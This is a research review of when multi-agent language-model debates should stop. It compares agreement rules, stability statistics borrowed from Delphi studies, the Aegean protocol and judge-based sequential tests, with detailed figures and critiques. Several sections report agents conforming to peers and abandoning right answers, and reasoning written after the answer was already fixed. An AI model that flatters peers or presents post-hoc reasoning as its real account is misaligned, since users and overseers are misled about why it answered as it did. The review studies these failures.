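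The researchers used Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, all fairly small open models. Their 2,400 questions cover knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and requests that a model should perhaps refuse. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer, which may be a fact, an annotator's judgment or an expected behaviour such as refusing.

After three rounds, unanimous wrong answers were more common under debate than under reflection with all three models. The rates were 9.8% and 6.6% for Qwen, and 19.2% and 11.8% for Llama. For Gemma, the rate was 3.6 percentage points higher under debate. The majority answer after debate was slightly more accurate than the vote at round 0, by 1.2 points with Qwen and Gemma and 0.5 with Llama, though the Llama gain could be chance.

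These accuracy figures cover only questions on which a program could read every agent's answer. When all questions are included, the gain from debate rises to about three points, because unreadable answers were most common in round 0 and lowered the accuracy of the first vote. Choi and colleagues had found the same kind of distortion when they changed how they extracted answers.

Most of the agreement came from groups converging on the initial majority's answer. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on that answer in 76% of cases with Qwen, 73% with Llama and 83% with Gemma. If the initial majority was wrong, debate ended with all three agents on its wrong answer 76% of the time for both Qwen and Llama. Under reflection, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. In such cases, a unanimity rule runs extra rounds and returns the answer that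 won the first vote, but the result no longer shows that an agent initially disagreed.

Overturning the majority was not generally a mistake. Among Llama groups that began split and became unanimous, 36% of those that ended right had overturned the initial majority, compared with 20% of those that ended wrong. For Qwen and Gemma, the two shares were nearly equal.

Batra and colleagues also ran 600 of the questions for twelve rounds. Among groups that disagreed at round 0, 94% to 99% were unanimous by round 12 under debate, compared with about 36% under reflection. Given enough rounds, debating groups will therefore almost always satisfy a unanimity rule, at least with identical agents of this size. On the disputed questions with a reference answer, 40% to 57% of debating groups ended in wrong consensus, compared with 9% to 21% of reflecting groups. Each figure is based on about 45 groups,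 so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

With Qwen, debate increased unanimity most on moral trade-offs (by 37 points) and public policy (by 34 points), where the benchmark deliberately has no reference answer. A system using an agreement rule would report those questions as settled, which is a further reason for caution.

### Answers fixed before the reasoning

Debate is supposed to work because agents weigh one another's arguments. Batra and colleagues tested when this happens. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, cut off its written reasoning at various points, and made the model choose an option immediately. The most revealing cut is at the very start, after the agent has read the previous round's messages but before it has written anything.

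When Qwen was forced to choose at that point, its choice already matched its eventual answer in 65.4% of the changes made under debate and 22.3% of those made under reflection. The rates were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. So in about half or more of the debate cases, the new answer was recoverable before the agent wrote its reasoning. Readers who take that reasoning as a record of how the agent changed its mind will often be misled.

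Part of the gap has a simpler explanation. Under reflection, the only answer in the prompt is the agent's own previous one, and the researchers selected responses that moved away from it, so an immediate choice that repeats the previous answer counts as a mismatch. Under debate, the prompt usually contains the answer the agent moves to. One of the controls fits this explanation. When the researchers inserted reasoning the model had written for another question, the match rate rose from 22.3% to 48.0% under reflection and fell to 52.6% under debate. Neutral filler of the same length left the gap intact.

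A model that chooses its answer early may still have considered its peers' arguments, because it can process an argument while reading it. The researchers measured how far a peer's answer alone, and its reasoning alone, moved the receiving agent from its own answer toward the peer's. With Qwen, the answer alone multiplied the odds in the peer's favour by about 1.8 on average, and the reasoning alone by about 3.7. The agents therefore depart from the martingale model by responding to more than a count of votes. But persuasive reasoning can be wrong, and these figures do not show that sound arguments moved the agents more than unsound ones.

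The agents also gave extra weight to text labelled as their own. When the researchers swapped the labels so that a peer's text appeared as the agent's own previous response, the odds in favour of that text rose by a factor of 2.1 for Qwen and 3.7 for Gemma. Giving the peer a strong rather than a poor track record had much more effect than calling it a tenured professor rather than an ordinary member of the public, and all three models trusted a professor with a poor record less than a peer with no description. Assigning expert titles to agents may therefore change who persuades whom, but claims about past reliability will change it more.

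### Effective independent voters

A single number can express how much independence remains in a group. Score each agent 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let σ² be the variance of one agent's score. The average of *n* uncorrelated scores has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The number of uncorrelated agents that would give the same variance is

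*n*(eff) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which for three agents is 3/(1 + 2ρ). Three uncorrelated agents count as three voters. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.5, and if they are always right or wrong together they count as one.

On questions disputed at round 0, the debating groups had between 1.51 and 1.87 effective voters after the first exchange and between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds. The reflecting groups still had between 1.70 and 2.10 at the end. A value of 1.07 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9. By the end, the second and third agents in a debating group added almost no information about the truth beyond the first agent's answer.

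Three copies of one model will not provide three independent opinions, whatever the stopping rule, because they tend to find the same questions easy or hard. Over all questions with a reference answer, Batra and colleagues measured only 1.27 to 1.62 effective voters after three rounds of reflection, even though the agents did not communicate. Debate lowered that to 1.07 for all three models.

The measure indicates how much weight the number of agreeing agents deserves, and a group with a low value can still give good answers. If debate raised a group's accuracy from 70% to 95% and made it unanimous every time, the group would still count as one effective voter. Only a comparison of accuracy can show how good the shared answers are.

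### How much of the convergence is conformity

Conformity, or sycophancy between agents, means adopting a position because others hold it. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as excessive agreement in which an agent puts harmony ahead of its assigned task. The definition is hard to apply because a change toward the majority looks the same whether the agent found its own mistake or gave in. Published rates of conformity depend heavily on how researchers handle this ambiguity.

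Yao and colleagues report a "disagreement collapse rate", which is the share of disagreements with at least one agent on the right answer that do not end with every agent on that answer. On common-sense questions, the rate was 86.4% for two copies of Llama 3.3-70B and 49.4% for three. The rate overstates conformity because it also counts debates in which the agents still disagreed after the last round.

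They also asked another model, GPT-5-mini, to rate from 0 to 100 how far each agent echoed the others. Across their settings on the same benchmark, the rating correlated at 0.902 with how often agents gave up right answers during disagreements. The two measures overlap, which makes the correlation weaker evidence than it appears. They instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning, and an agent that abandons a right answer in a disagreement has usually moved to match someone. The rating also relies on the agents' written reasoning, which often comes after the choice of answer.

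Their experiment with prompts is more convincing, because it changed the agents' agreeableness directly. They wrote eight instructions, from a "troublemaker", who reasons independently and is willing to disagree, to a "peacemaker", who seeks harmony even if accuracy suffers. For two copies of Qwen3-32B on the common-sense questions, accuracy ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% across the combinations and was lowest with two peacemakers. For Qwen3-32B paired with Llama 3.3-70B, it ranged from 79.0% to 82.1% and was highest with two troublemakers. The largest range, on MMLU-Pro, was 5.9 points. Excessive agreeableness therefore lowers accuracy, but changing the instructions recovers only a few points, and hardly any when both agents are the same model.

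Bertalanič and Fortuna measure "modal sycophancy", the probability that an agent adopts the most common answer of the previous round. It reached 85.5% for Qwen2.5-7B on difficult science, logic and accounting questions. The rate includes agents that moved to a right answer, so it does not show how often following the majority led to an error. Seeing fewer peers made little difference on hard arithmetic, where the rate was 69.4% when each agent read two others and 73.4% when it read all nine.

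Their comparison with agents that revised alone avoids this ambiguity. On the science, logic and accounting questions, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen agents shared the most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after revising alone, but accuracy was lower after debate, at 60.7% compared with 66.7%. Llama-3.1-8B agents also agreed more after debate, by 15.6 points on those questions and 21.1 on hard arithmetic, with no gain in accuracy. The extra agreement in these teams therefore cannot have come mainly from agents finding correct answers together.

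Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute some of the loss to the vote. On the same questions, Qwen agents abandoned 12.9% of their right answers and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. They interpret this as a net gain for the individual agents that the vote failed to preserve. But the two rates apply to different numbers of answers. If 60% of answers are initially right, agents lose 0.60 × 12.9 = 7.7 percentage points of accuracy and gain 0.40 × 18.9 = 7.6, which leaves no net gain for the vote to preserve.

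They also argue that at least one of the ten agents often had the right answer when the vote was wrong. This is weak evidence on a four-option test, because ten agents guessing at random would include the right answer 94% of the time.

Debate does not always produce agreement. On hard arithmetic, teams of Ministral-3-8B agreed less after debate than after revising alone (42.3% against 55.2%), and they were also less accurate (20.7% against 48.3%). Agents that had the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' responses. With an agreement rule, many of these failures would at least have shown up as disagreement.

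### The case for waiting for agreement

When agents reach a consensus, it is usually correct. In the main experiment by Wang and colleagues, 4,020 of 4,158 questions ended in unanimous agreement, and the shared answer was right on 3,434 of them, or 85.4%. The exchange also raised the accuracy of the majority vote in all eight fields, by 12.4 points in engineering and 5.9 in both law and physics. If mistakes do little harm and nobody is available to review disputes, these results may justify letting the agents talk until they agree.

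The gains may not have required several agents, since a single model could apparently achieve much of the same improvement by reviewing its own answers. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 58.4% to 78.3% in engineering when it did this, compared with 80.0% for the debating team. In chemistry it scored 88.7% against the team's 88.6%, and the team's largest lead in any field was 2.5 points.

*L-MAD* offers direct evidence that consensus can beat voting, at least with some models. Nguyen and colleagues asked three agents with different expert roles 264 yes-or-no questions about whether articles of Japanese law support a claim. In the consensus version, the agents talked until they agreed, but a supermajority was enough if they reached the round limit. In the voting version, they talked for a fixed number of rounds and then ranked the answers. The last column shows the results when one model answered each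 question three times with no exchange and the majority answer was used.

| Model | Consensus | Voting after debate | Three separate answers, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.5% | 84.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5% | 68.5% | 73.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that larger models can use the pressure to agree to find errors, whereas smaller ones agree too soon and do better if they vote. This is consistent with the conformity found in other small models, but the evidence that size matters is weak. Consensus and voting differ by only two to four points, and sampling error on 264 questions is about two points for the higher scores. Three of the four models belong to one family. Qwen3-30B-A3B is also a questionable example of a large model, since it uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion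 parameters for each token.

The two versions differ in how long they run as well as in whether the agents must agree. The consensus version can stop as soon as the agents are unanimous, while the voting version runs all its rounds. Both can end in a vote, because with three agents and two possible answers, a supermajority at the round limit amounts to a majority vote. In the voting version with Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell as the number of rounds increased, so some of the advantage of consensus in the two larger models may come from stopping sooner. To find out, researchers would have to compare consensus with a vote taken after the same number of rounds on each question. For Qwen3-32B, the agents that did not communicate had the best of the three results.

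## Stopping when positions no longer change

A stability rule can end deliberation when positions stop changing, even if the group is still split, whereas an agreement rule keeps a divided group deliberating until the round limit. The idea of stopping at stability comes from the Delphi method, which Dalkey and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to collect the judgment of human experts without gathering them in a room.

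In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers send back a summary of the answers and ask everyone to confirm or revise their own. Kalaian and Kasim (2012), in *Terminating Sequential Delphi Survey Data Collection*, describe a common version in which the organisers ask open questions in the first round and turn the replies into a list of items for the experts to rate in the second. The organisers drop each item from later questionnaires once the answers to it have settled. The result is a statistic computed from every expert's final answers, and the experts need not agree.

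Stability is a natural stopping point for a method that tolerates disagreement. According to *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (Rowe, 2001), the standard Delphi procedure continues until the panel's responses show some stability, but studies seldom go beyond one or two iterations. Many panels have therefore worked under something close to a low round limit.

### Stability without agreement, and agreement without stability

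A system checks for agreement by comparing the agents' answers within a single round. It checks for stability by comparing each agent's answer with the same agent's answer in the previous round, so it needs at least two rounds. The two properties can occur in any combination. The table shows three agents over three consecutive rounds, where agreement requires unanimity and stability requires all answers to stay the same across two transitions between rounds.

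| State | Positions in three rounds | Agreement rule | Stability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and agreed | B B B, then B B B, then B B B | Stops in the first round shown | Stops in the third |
| Stable and split | A B B, then A B B, then A B B | Continues to the round limit | Stops in the third |
| Moving and split | A A B, then A B B, then B A B | Continues | Continues |
| Briefly agreed | A B B, then B B B, then A B B | Stops in the second | Continues |

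If the agents stay split, the output under the agreement rule shows only that the debate reached the round limit, while the stability rule can report the split. The agreement rule can also stop on a brief agreement and return an answer that one of the agents would have abandoned a round later.

Batra and colleagues ran twelve-round debates between copies of one small model, and splits seldom lasted. In such teams, positions may hold for a few rounds and then change again, as they did in the constructed example. Other groups stay divided however long they talk, and models of lasting disagreement are meant to explain why.

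A small human study shows that agreement and stability can diverge. For *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* (2007), Holey, Feeley and colleagues asked twelve students of nursing, occupational therapy and physiotherapy to rate eight statements about teamwork and rank them by importance, in three rounds by email. They measured stability with weighted kappa, which compares each person's ranking in one round with their own ranking in another. A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more similarity than chance.

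On one statement, 42% of the students disagreed in the first round and none disagreed in the third, but kappa between the last two rounds was only 0.49, so the students were still revising the statement's rank. On another, a third of the students still disagreed at the end, but kappa was 0.75, so the ranks they gave it had largely stopped changing.

The comparison is imperfect because the researchers measured agreement using the ratings and stability using the rankings. They also reworded some statements between rounds to bring the panel closer to agreement, so a student's answer may have changed because the wording changed. A stability rule for AI agents has the same weakness if the prompt changes between rounds.

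### The chi-squared test on group totals

Dajani, Sincoff and Talley, in *Stability and Agreement Criteria for the Termination of Delphi Studies* (1979), argued that researchers should establish stability before they assess consensus, because agreement means little while the answers are still changing. They proposed a chi-squared test for stability between successive rounds, such as two rounds in which twenty experts answer a yes-or-no question.

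| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 12 | 8 |
| Round 2 | 14 | 6 |

If the round made no difference, the best estimate for each round would be the average, 13 yes and 7 no. For each of the four cells, the test squares the gap between the observed and expected numbers and divides it by the expected number. The total is

1/13 + 1/13 + 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.44.

For a table of this size, a total above 3.84 indicates a significant difference at the usual 5% level. The total here is far below that, so the panel counts as stable under this test.

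Holey and colleagues object that this test shows whether responses are independent of the round, which they distinguish from whether responses are stable between rounds. The objection is partly right, because the test cannot show whether any particular expert kept the same answer. But the test does capture the stability of the group's totals, since the proportions of yes and no are the same in both rounds if the answers don't depend on the round.

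The test also treats the forty answers as coming from forty people, when twenty people each answered twice. For this reason, Kalaian and Kasim advise against another test, which compares the spread of answers in two rounds.

For groups of AI agents, group size is the bigger problem. A small group can change a great deal without producing a significant result, and the researcher then takes the lack of significance as evidence that nothing changed. Even with twenty experts, a move from 12 to 17 yes votes gives a total of only 3.13. With seven agents, a move from a four-to-three split to unanimity gives 3.82, just under the threshold.

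With three agents and two possible answers, only a reversal from one unanimous answer to the other exceeds the threshold. In the constructed example, the majority switched from A to B in the first exchange. The chi-squared total for that change is 0.67, so the group would have counted as stable immediately. The test's usual approximation is also unreliable with so few answers, which is another reason not to use it on a single small deliberation.

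### When the totals stand still and the individuals move

Suppose two panels of twenty experts each vote 12 yes and 8 no in both rounds. In panel X nobody changes their vote, while in panel Y six experts switch from yes to no and six others switch from no to yes.

| | Panel X | Panel Y |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in both rounds | 12 | 6 |
| Yes, then no | 0 | 6 |
| No, then yes | 0 | 6 |
| No in both rounds | 8 | 2 |
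| Experts who changed | 0 | 12 |
| Chi-squared on the totals | 0 | 0 |
| Kappa | 1.00 | −0.25 |

The chi-squared test gives both panels a perfect result, although only 40% of the experts in panel Y repeated their answer. Kappa distinguishes the panels because it compares that share with the share expected if the second answers were unrelated to the first, which is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Kappa is the difference between the two shares divided by the largest possible difference, so for panel Y it is (0.40 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = −0.25.

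A test that uses data on individuals can still miss such movement. For yes-or-no items, Kalaian and Kasim suggest McNemar's test, which uses only the experts who changed their answers and detects a net shift toward one side. It squares the difference between the numbers moving each way and divides by their sum. In panel Y, six experts moved each way, so the result is (6 − 6)²/12 = 0 and the organisers would drop the item as settled.

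Kalaian and Kasim give two invented examples in which most experts change their ratings but a statistical test finds no significant change. In one, eleven experts rate an item from 1 to 5 in two rounds, and ten of them change their rating, three by as much as three points. A paired t-test of whether the average change differs from zero gives a p-value of 0.18. In the other, seven of eight experts change their rating but the average stays the same, and a similar test on ranks gives a p-value of 0.93. Kalaian and Kasim conclude in both cases that there was little change and that the item should be dropped from the survey.

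They also suggest measuring the correlation between each expert's ratings in successive rounds and continuing the survey unless it is high enough. In their example, the correlation for six experts is 0.77, below the 0.829 needed for significance, so the item goes into another round. (They put ratings into a formula meant for ranks. With ranks the correlation is about 0.64, which leads to the same decision.) This test requires evidence of stability rather than evidence of change, which is safer for a small group. But it can miss a shift that all the experts share, since the correlation would be perfect if every expert raised their rating by one point.

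Chaffin and Talley extended the work of Dajani and colleagues by testing individual stability before group stability. According to Holey and colleagues, Chaffin and Talley argued that the individual test provides more information. Holey and colleagues recommend caution here too, because the method still relies on chi-squared. One way to apply chi-squared to individuals is to tabulate each person's first answer against their second. If ten experts say yes, ten say no and all twenty then switch answers, chi-squared is 20, the same as if nobody had changed their answer. This is because the test measures how well the first answer predicts the second, and it predicts perfectly in both cases. Kappa is −1 for the complete switch and 1 for no change, so it is the better choice.

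A system of AI agents records every position, so it can count the agents that changed their answer. The simplest individual stability rule stops the deliberation when that count has been zero for a set number of transitions between rounds. If the answers are drafts of text, no two will match exactly, so the system has to compare their similarity instead.

Missing answers can distort even a simple count. Two of the twelve students in the study by Holey and colleagues skipped the second round, and both disagreed with one of the statements in the third. The share of respondents who disagreed with it rose from 30% to 33% between those rounds, but among the ten students who answered in both, the number fell from three to two. An agent that times out or gives an unreadable answer can distort the count in the same way, so a stability rule should compare only agents with answers in both rounds and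 record how many it left out.

The number of quiet transitions to require depends on the size of the group. If each of *n* agents independently has a probability *h* of changing its answer at each transition, the probability that nobody changes for *k* transitions is (1 − *h*)ⁿᵏ. With three agents and *h* = 0.1, the probability of one quiet transition is 73%, and of two in a row 53%. A rule that requires two would therefore often stop this group, even though there is a 27% chance that someone would change in the next round. With seven agents, the probability of two in a row is only 23%, so the same rule is much stricter. Real agents are not independent, and they may become less likely to change when each new prompt repeats the same answers, so a designer would have to estimate these probabilities from past deliberations.

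### A stability test on a batch of questions

The best-known stability test for debating language models comes from Hu and colleagues, whose theorem about debate and voting appeared earlier. Their agents are judges that evaluate an answer or choose between answers, and their five-step test tracks how many of these judges are right.

1. After each round, count the judges who gave the right answer to each question. With seven judges, each count is between 0 and 7.
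2. Fit a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions to the counts from all the questions. In a Beta-Binomial distribution, the probability that a judge is right varies from question to question along a Beta curve, and the number of right judges follows from that probability. Two such distributions together can describe a set in which the judges are nearly all right on some questions and nearly all wrong on others.
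3. Use the fitted curves to calculate, for every accuracy level from 0 to 1, the share of the distribution that lies below it. This is the cumulative distribution.
4. Find the largest vertical gap between this round's cumulative distribution and the previous round's, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
5. Stop when the gap has been below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds.

Step 2 fits the two distributions using expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating how likely each count is to belong to each distribution and adjusting the distributions to fit those estimates. It stops when the fit barely improves or after 100 iterations.

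The second quiet round in step 5 matters in practice. With Gemini-2.0-Flash on JudgeAnything, a benchmark of judgments about images, the gap fell below 0.05 by round 3, rose again and did not settle until round 6. The convergence test stopped the deliberation at round 8.

The procedure cannot decide when to stop a debate on one new question. Step 1 requires the right answers, and step 2 requires counts from many questions, because a single count between 0 and 7 cannot determine the shape of two distributions. The procedure produces one stopping round for a whole dataset and model. A user could run the test on a calibration set of past cases with known answers, then use the resulting round as a fixed limit for new questions of the same kind. The limit would then vary between tasks but not between easy and hard questions within a task. Counting votes for the most common answer would remove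 the need for an answer key, but the test would still require a batch of questions, and Hu and colleagues report no results for this version.

The test can also miss movement in the same way as a test on group totals. Suppose all seven judges are right on 60 of 100 questions and wrong on the other 40. If they all then switch their answers on ten questions of each kind, the distribution is unchanged and the gap is zero, although the group has changed its answer to 20% of the questions. The distribution can also be stable while the judges agree on many wrong answers, because a question on which all seven remain wrong contributes as much to stability as one on which they remain right.

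Across the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, the test stopped the debate after 5.1 rounds on average, and accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than in the ten-round debate. Early stopping lowered accuracy in 18 combinations and left it unchanged in the other four, so the later rounds probably helped slightly.

The number of rounds saved overstates the computation saved, because the basic debate procedure already stops when the judges are unanimous. In JudgeBench, judges choose the better of two responses, so a group with zero or seven correct judges is unanimous, and most groups had reached that point by round 2. If those debates had already ended, stopping the rest at round 6 instead of round 10 would save model calls only on the minority of questions still in dispute.

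A comparison with a fixed limit of three rounds is less favourable. The table shows results for seven copies of Gemini-2.0-Flash.

| Benchmark | Stability test stopped at round | Accuracy with the test | Accuracy after 3 rounds | Accuracy with a 10-round limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench | 4 | 81.7% | 81.4% | 82.3% |
| JudgeBench | 6 | 67.7% | 67.6% | 68.1% |
| LLMBar | 5 | 81.3% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
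| TruthfulQA | 5 | 73.8% | 73.4% | 74.3% |
| MLLM-Judge | 5 | 68.6% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| JudgeAnything | 8 | 85.7% | 85.1% | 85.7% |

Hu and colleagues write that adaptive stopping used fewer rounds on average in this comparison, but their figures show that it used more on all six benchmarks. It averaged 5.5 rounds, almost twice the fixed limit of three, and gained about 0.3 points. For this model, the fixed limit would have performed almost as well.

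The threshold of 0.05 is also a choice, and it affects how long a debate runs. On JudgeBench, a threshold of 0.20 stopped the debate at round 4, 0.05 and 0.08 stopped it at round 6, and 0.01 never stopped it before the limit. Hu and colleagues recommend a value between 0.05 and 0.10 because the distribution is stable by the time the debate stops. They don't compare accuracy across thresholds, so their results don't show which one best balances accuracy against extra rounds.

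### Committing to an answer that lasts

For a single live question, Ruan and colleagues' Aegean protocol combines agreement with stability. It adapts the consensus protocols that keep records consistent across several computers. In those protocols, a value stays accepted once a majority has accepted it. A majority among language models can disappear in the next round, so Aegean commits to an answer only after at least α agents have supported it for β consecutive rounds. By default, there are three agents, α and β are both 2, and the limit is five rounds.

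In the example from the first section, the agents' answers changed from 17, 17 and 13 to 13, 17 and 13. With β = 1, the system would commit to 17, which is wrong. With β = 2, the new majority for 13 restarts the count at one, and the system commits to 13 if at least two agents still give it in the following round.

Ruan and colleagues tested this persistence requirement on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Adding one confirming round, by raising β from 1 to 2, increased accuracy from 85% to about 98%. Raising β to 3 or 4 added delay without improving accuracy further. Time per problem was 4.8 seconds at β = 1 and 9.7 seconds at β = 4. These problems are easy for current models, so the best value of β could differ on questions where a mistaken majority persists.

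Requiring more agents to agree helped less. On olympiad mathematics with five open models, accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or all five had to agree (α = 3, 4 or 5), but the time per problem rose from 1,346 to 1,695 seconds.

The rule does not check that the same agents keep supporting an answer. With three agents and α = 2, two successive majorities for an answer must share at least one member, but the other supporter may change. The rule can also return one side's answer when a disagreement is lasting. In the constructed example, two of the three agents chose B in rounds 1 and 2, so Aegean would return B in round 2. That saves one round compared with the stability rule and two compared with unanimity. The system must report the vote separately to show that an agent still disagreed.

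Ruan and colleagues also prove that the quality of successive outputs never falls, but they assume that an agent who reads a set of solutions will produce one at least as good as the best of them. If that were true, a single right answer among those shared would make every agent right after one exchange. Groups would also never abandon a right answer through discussion, yet many did in earlier experiments.

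Their own check only partly supports the assumption. They showed solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, to the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 3% to 54.4%. But DeepSeek-R1 had solved 70% of the problems, so under the assumption Llama should have reached at least 70%. It must have failed to adopt a correct solution on at least 15% of the problems. DeepSeek-R1 changed only 10 of its 90 AIME answers after seeing Llama's work, and improved slightly overall. The experiment is good evidence that a weak model can learn from a strong one, but much weaker evidence for the guarantee.

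A second proof shows that the protocol always produces an output, but it covers only the basic version, in which a coordinating agent may return a solution after two rounds of revision, and not the thresholds α and β. Three agents that keep three different answers, or whose majority changes every round, will never satisfy α = 2 and β = 2. The system therefore still needs its round limit and a decision about what to return at that limit.

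Aegean was considerably faster than a system that ran for a fixed number of rounds and then took a majority vote. With GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average time fell from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds on GSM8K and from 543.6 to 198.8 seconds on olympiad problems. In the main accuracy comparison, Aegean scored 97% on GSM8K and 47% on the olympiad problems, while the fixed-round system scored 98% and 49.5%. Aegean's agents generated far fewer tokens on GSM8K (1,300 instead of 5,700) but only modestly fewer on the olympiad problems (64,800 instead of 73,800).

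Some of that speed comes from not waiting for slow agents, rather than from the stopping rule. The comparison system waited for every agent in every round, and on AIME the slowest model took 370.6 seconds per round while the fastest took 5.8. Aegean cancels the remaining agents as soon as enough of the others have agreed for long enough. This gives quick models more influence over the result than slow ones, which may be slow because they reason at greater length. If a cancelled agent was about to disagree, its objection is never recorded, and the system may report an answer as unanimous when only the agents that had finished agreed on it.

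## Stopping when a judge's scores give enough evidence

Agreement and stability rules use only the agents' answers. A judge can also read their arguments, so it can end a debate when one side has made its case, even if the other side will not concede. This suits debates between agents assigned to opposite answers. In the simplest version, the judge decides after each round whether it has heard enough. In a more complex version, it gives a score after each round, and the debate ends when the scores add up to enough evidence.

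### A model that can end the debate

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had one agent propose an answer and another disagree with it. After each round, a judge ended the debate if it decided that the correct solution had emerged. If the judge was still undecided after three rounds, it had to extract an answer from the whole exchange. In the main experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo played all three roles.

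On 200 arithmetic puzzles written to invite a wrong first guess, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 29.5% with a majority vote among several of its own answers, and 37.0% with the debate. The researchers studied when the judge ended debates on another task, translating Chinese sentences that are easy to take too literally. Most debates ended after one round. The longer ones were about sentences whose translations human raters scored lower, so the judge seemed to extend debates on harder cases.

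The researchers then made the judge answer at a set round. Of the set rounds, round 1 gave the highest score on an automatic measure of translation quality, but the score was still lower than when the judge chose when to stop. They conclude that the judge stopped at good moments. However, setting the round also changed the judge's task from deciding whether a solution had emerged to extracting one, which may explain some of the difference.

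A judge may also be biased. In debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a GPT-4 judge chose GPT-4's answer in 136 of 200 debates when GPT-4 was the opposing side, and in 120 of 200 when it was the proposing side. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a preference for the judge's own model. But GPT-4 was also the stronger debater, so its answers may have been better. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to give the same debates to a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge.

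*Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) still uses this design. Its moderator prompt tells the model not to decide until it is certain and advises it to wait for at least two exchanges between the debaters.

### Human judges who pay for each round

A study with human judges gives some support for a minimum number of rounds. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, staged debates about science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. One debater defended the right answer to a question and the other a wrong one, and both could quote short passages. At each turn, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue. The judge's score was

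log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue.

The first term rewards judges for reporting their true beliefs, and the second subtracts 0.05 for each extra round. When a judge whose probabilities are accurate goes from 80% to 90% sure, the expected first term rises from −0.72 to −0.47, which offsets the penalty for about five rounds. The judge should stop when the next round is likely to add less than 0.05 to the first term. Unlike an agreement or stability rule, this rule takes into account both the expected benefit of another round and the penalty for it.

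Debates between people averaged 2.7 rounds, and the judges were right in 84% of 154 cases. With a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges took an average of 4.0 rounds and were right in 74% of cases. Each round of human debate raised the first term of the judge's score by an average of 0.09, which was more than the penalty for the round. When GPT-4 played both debaters, the average gain per round was close to zero, but judges kept the debates going. They averaged a score of −1.20, although they could have earned −1 by declaring both answers equally likely and stopping at once.

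Judges also stopped too soon. In 25% of the wrongly decided human debates, the judge had stopped after a single round. In another 8%, the judge had stopped immediately after switching to the other answer, so neither debater could respond to the new reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations. The evidence for this is thin, because the percentages correspond to about six and two debates. The researchers also classified only wrong decisions, so the figures don't show how often stopping early led to a right one.

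Judges' certainty was also unreliable. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. How well it works to prompt a judge to wait until it is certain therefore depends on how closely the judge's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Training a judge when to stop

Model judges can also stop too late. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu and colleagues found that an untrained moderator often used nearly all of its five rounds. They trained the moderator by rewarding it for stopping once at least one debater had given the right answer, for continuing when none had, and for reporting the right answer when it stopped. The trained moderator used substantially fewer rounds.

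This reward trains the moderator to look for a right answer, whether or not the debaters agree on it. The moderator needs an answer key only during training. However, the reward favours continuing to the round limit when no debater ever solves the question, so the system uses the most computation on questions where debate is least productive.

Learned stopping by itself had little effect on accuracy. Across five benchmarks, the stopping-only variant described earlier, which uses a majority vote to choose the answer, scored between 1.1 points lower and 1.6 points higher than ordinary majority-vote debate. These differences are within sampling error.

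### Wald's sequential test

When a judge simply ends a debate, nobody knows how often it will do so wrongly. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes the sequential probability ratio test, a method for controlling such errors when evidence arrives one piece at a time. The test originated in industrial quality control, where an inspector checks items one by one and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject the batch.

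Morandi applied this test to debates. After each round, a judge reads the agents' latest positions and gives a consensus score *s* between 0 and 1. The test uses the scores to choose between the hypothesis that the agents have converged and the hypothesis that they have not. The paper cites Liang and colleagues, whose judge could stop a debate early, but it describes all earlier debate systems as using a fixed number of rounds.

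The designer needs two curves, *f*₁ for the scores that converged debates produce and *f*₀ for the scores that unconverged debates produce. If a score is three times as probable under *f*₁ as under *f*₀, it favours convergence by a ratio of 3. Ratios from successive rounds multiply, so their logarithms add up to a running total:

Λ = ln[*f*₁(*s*₁)/*f*₀(*s*₁)] + ln[*f*₁(*s*₂)/*f*₀(*s*₂)] + ...

The designer also chooses α, the accepted probability of declaring consensus in an unconverged debate, and β, the accepted probability of declaring no consensus in a converged one. The upper boundary is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower boundary is ln(β/(1 − α)). With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are ln 19 = 2.94 and −2.94. The debate ends in consensus if the total reaches the upper boundary and in no consensus if it reaches the lower one. If it reaches neither within the round limit, which Morandi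 set at eight, the outcome is "limit reached".

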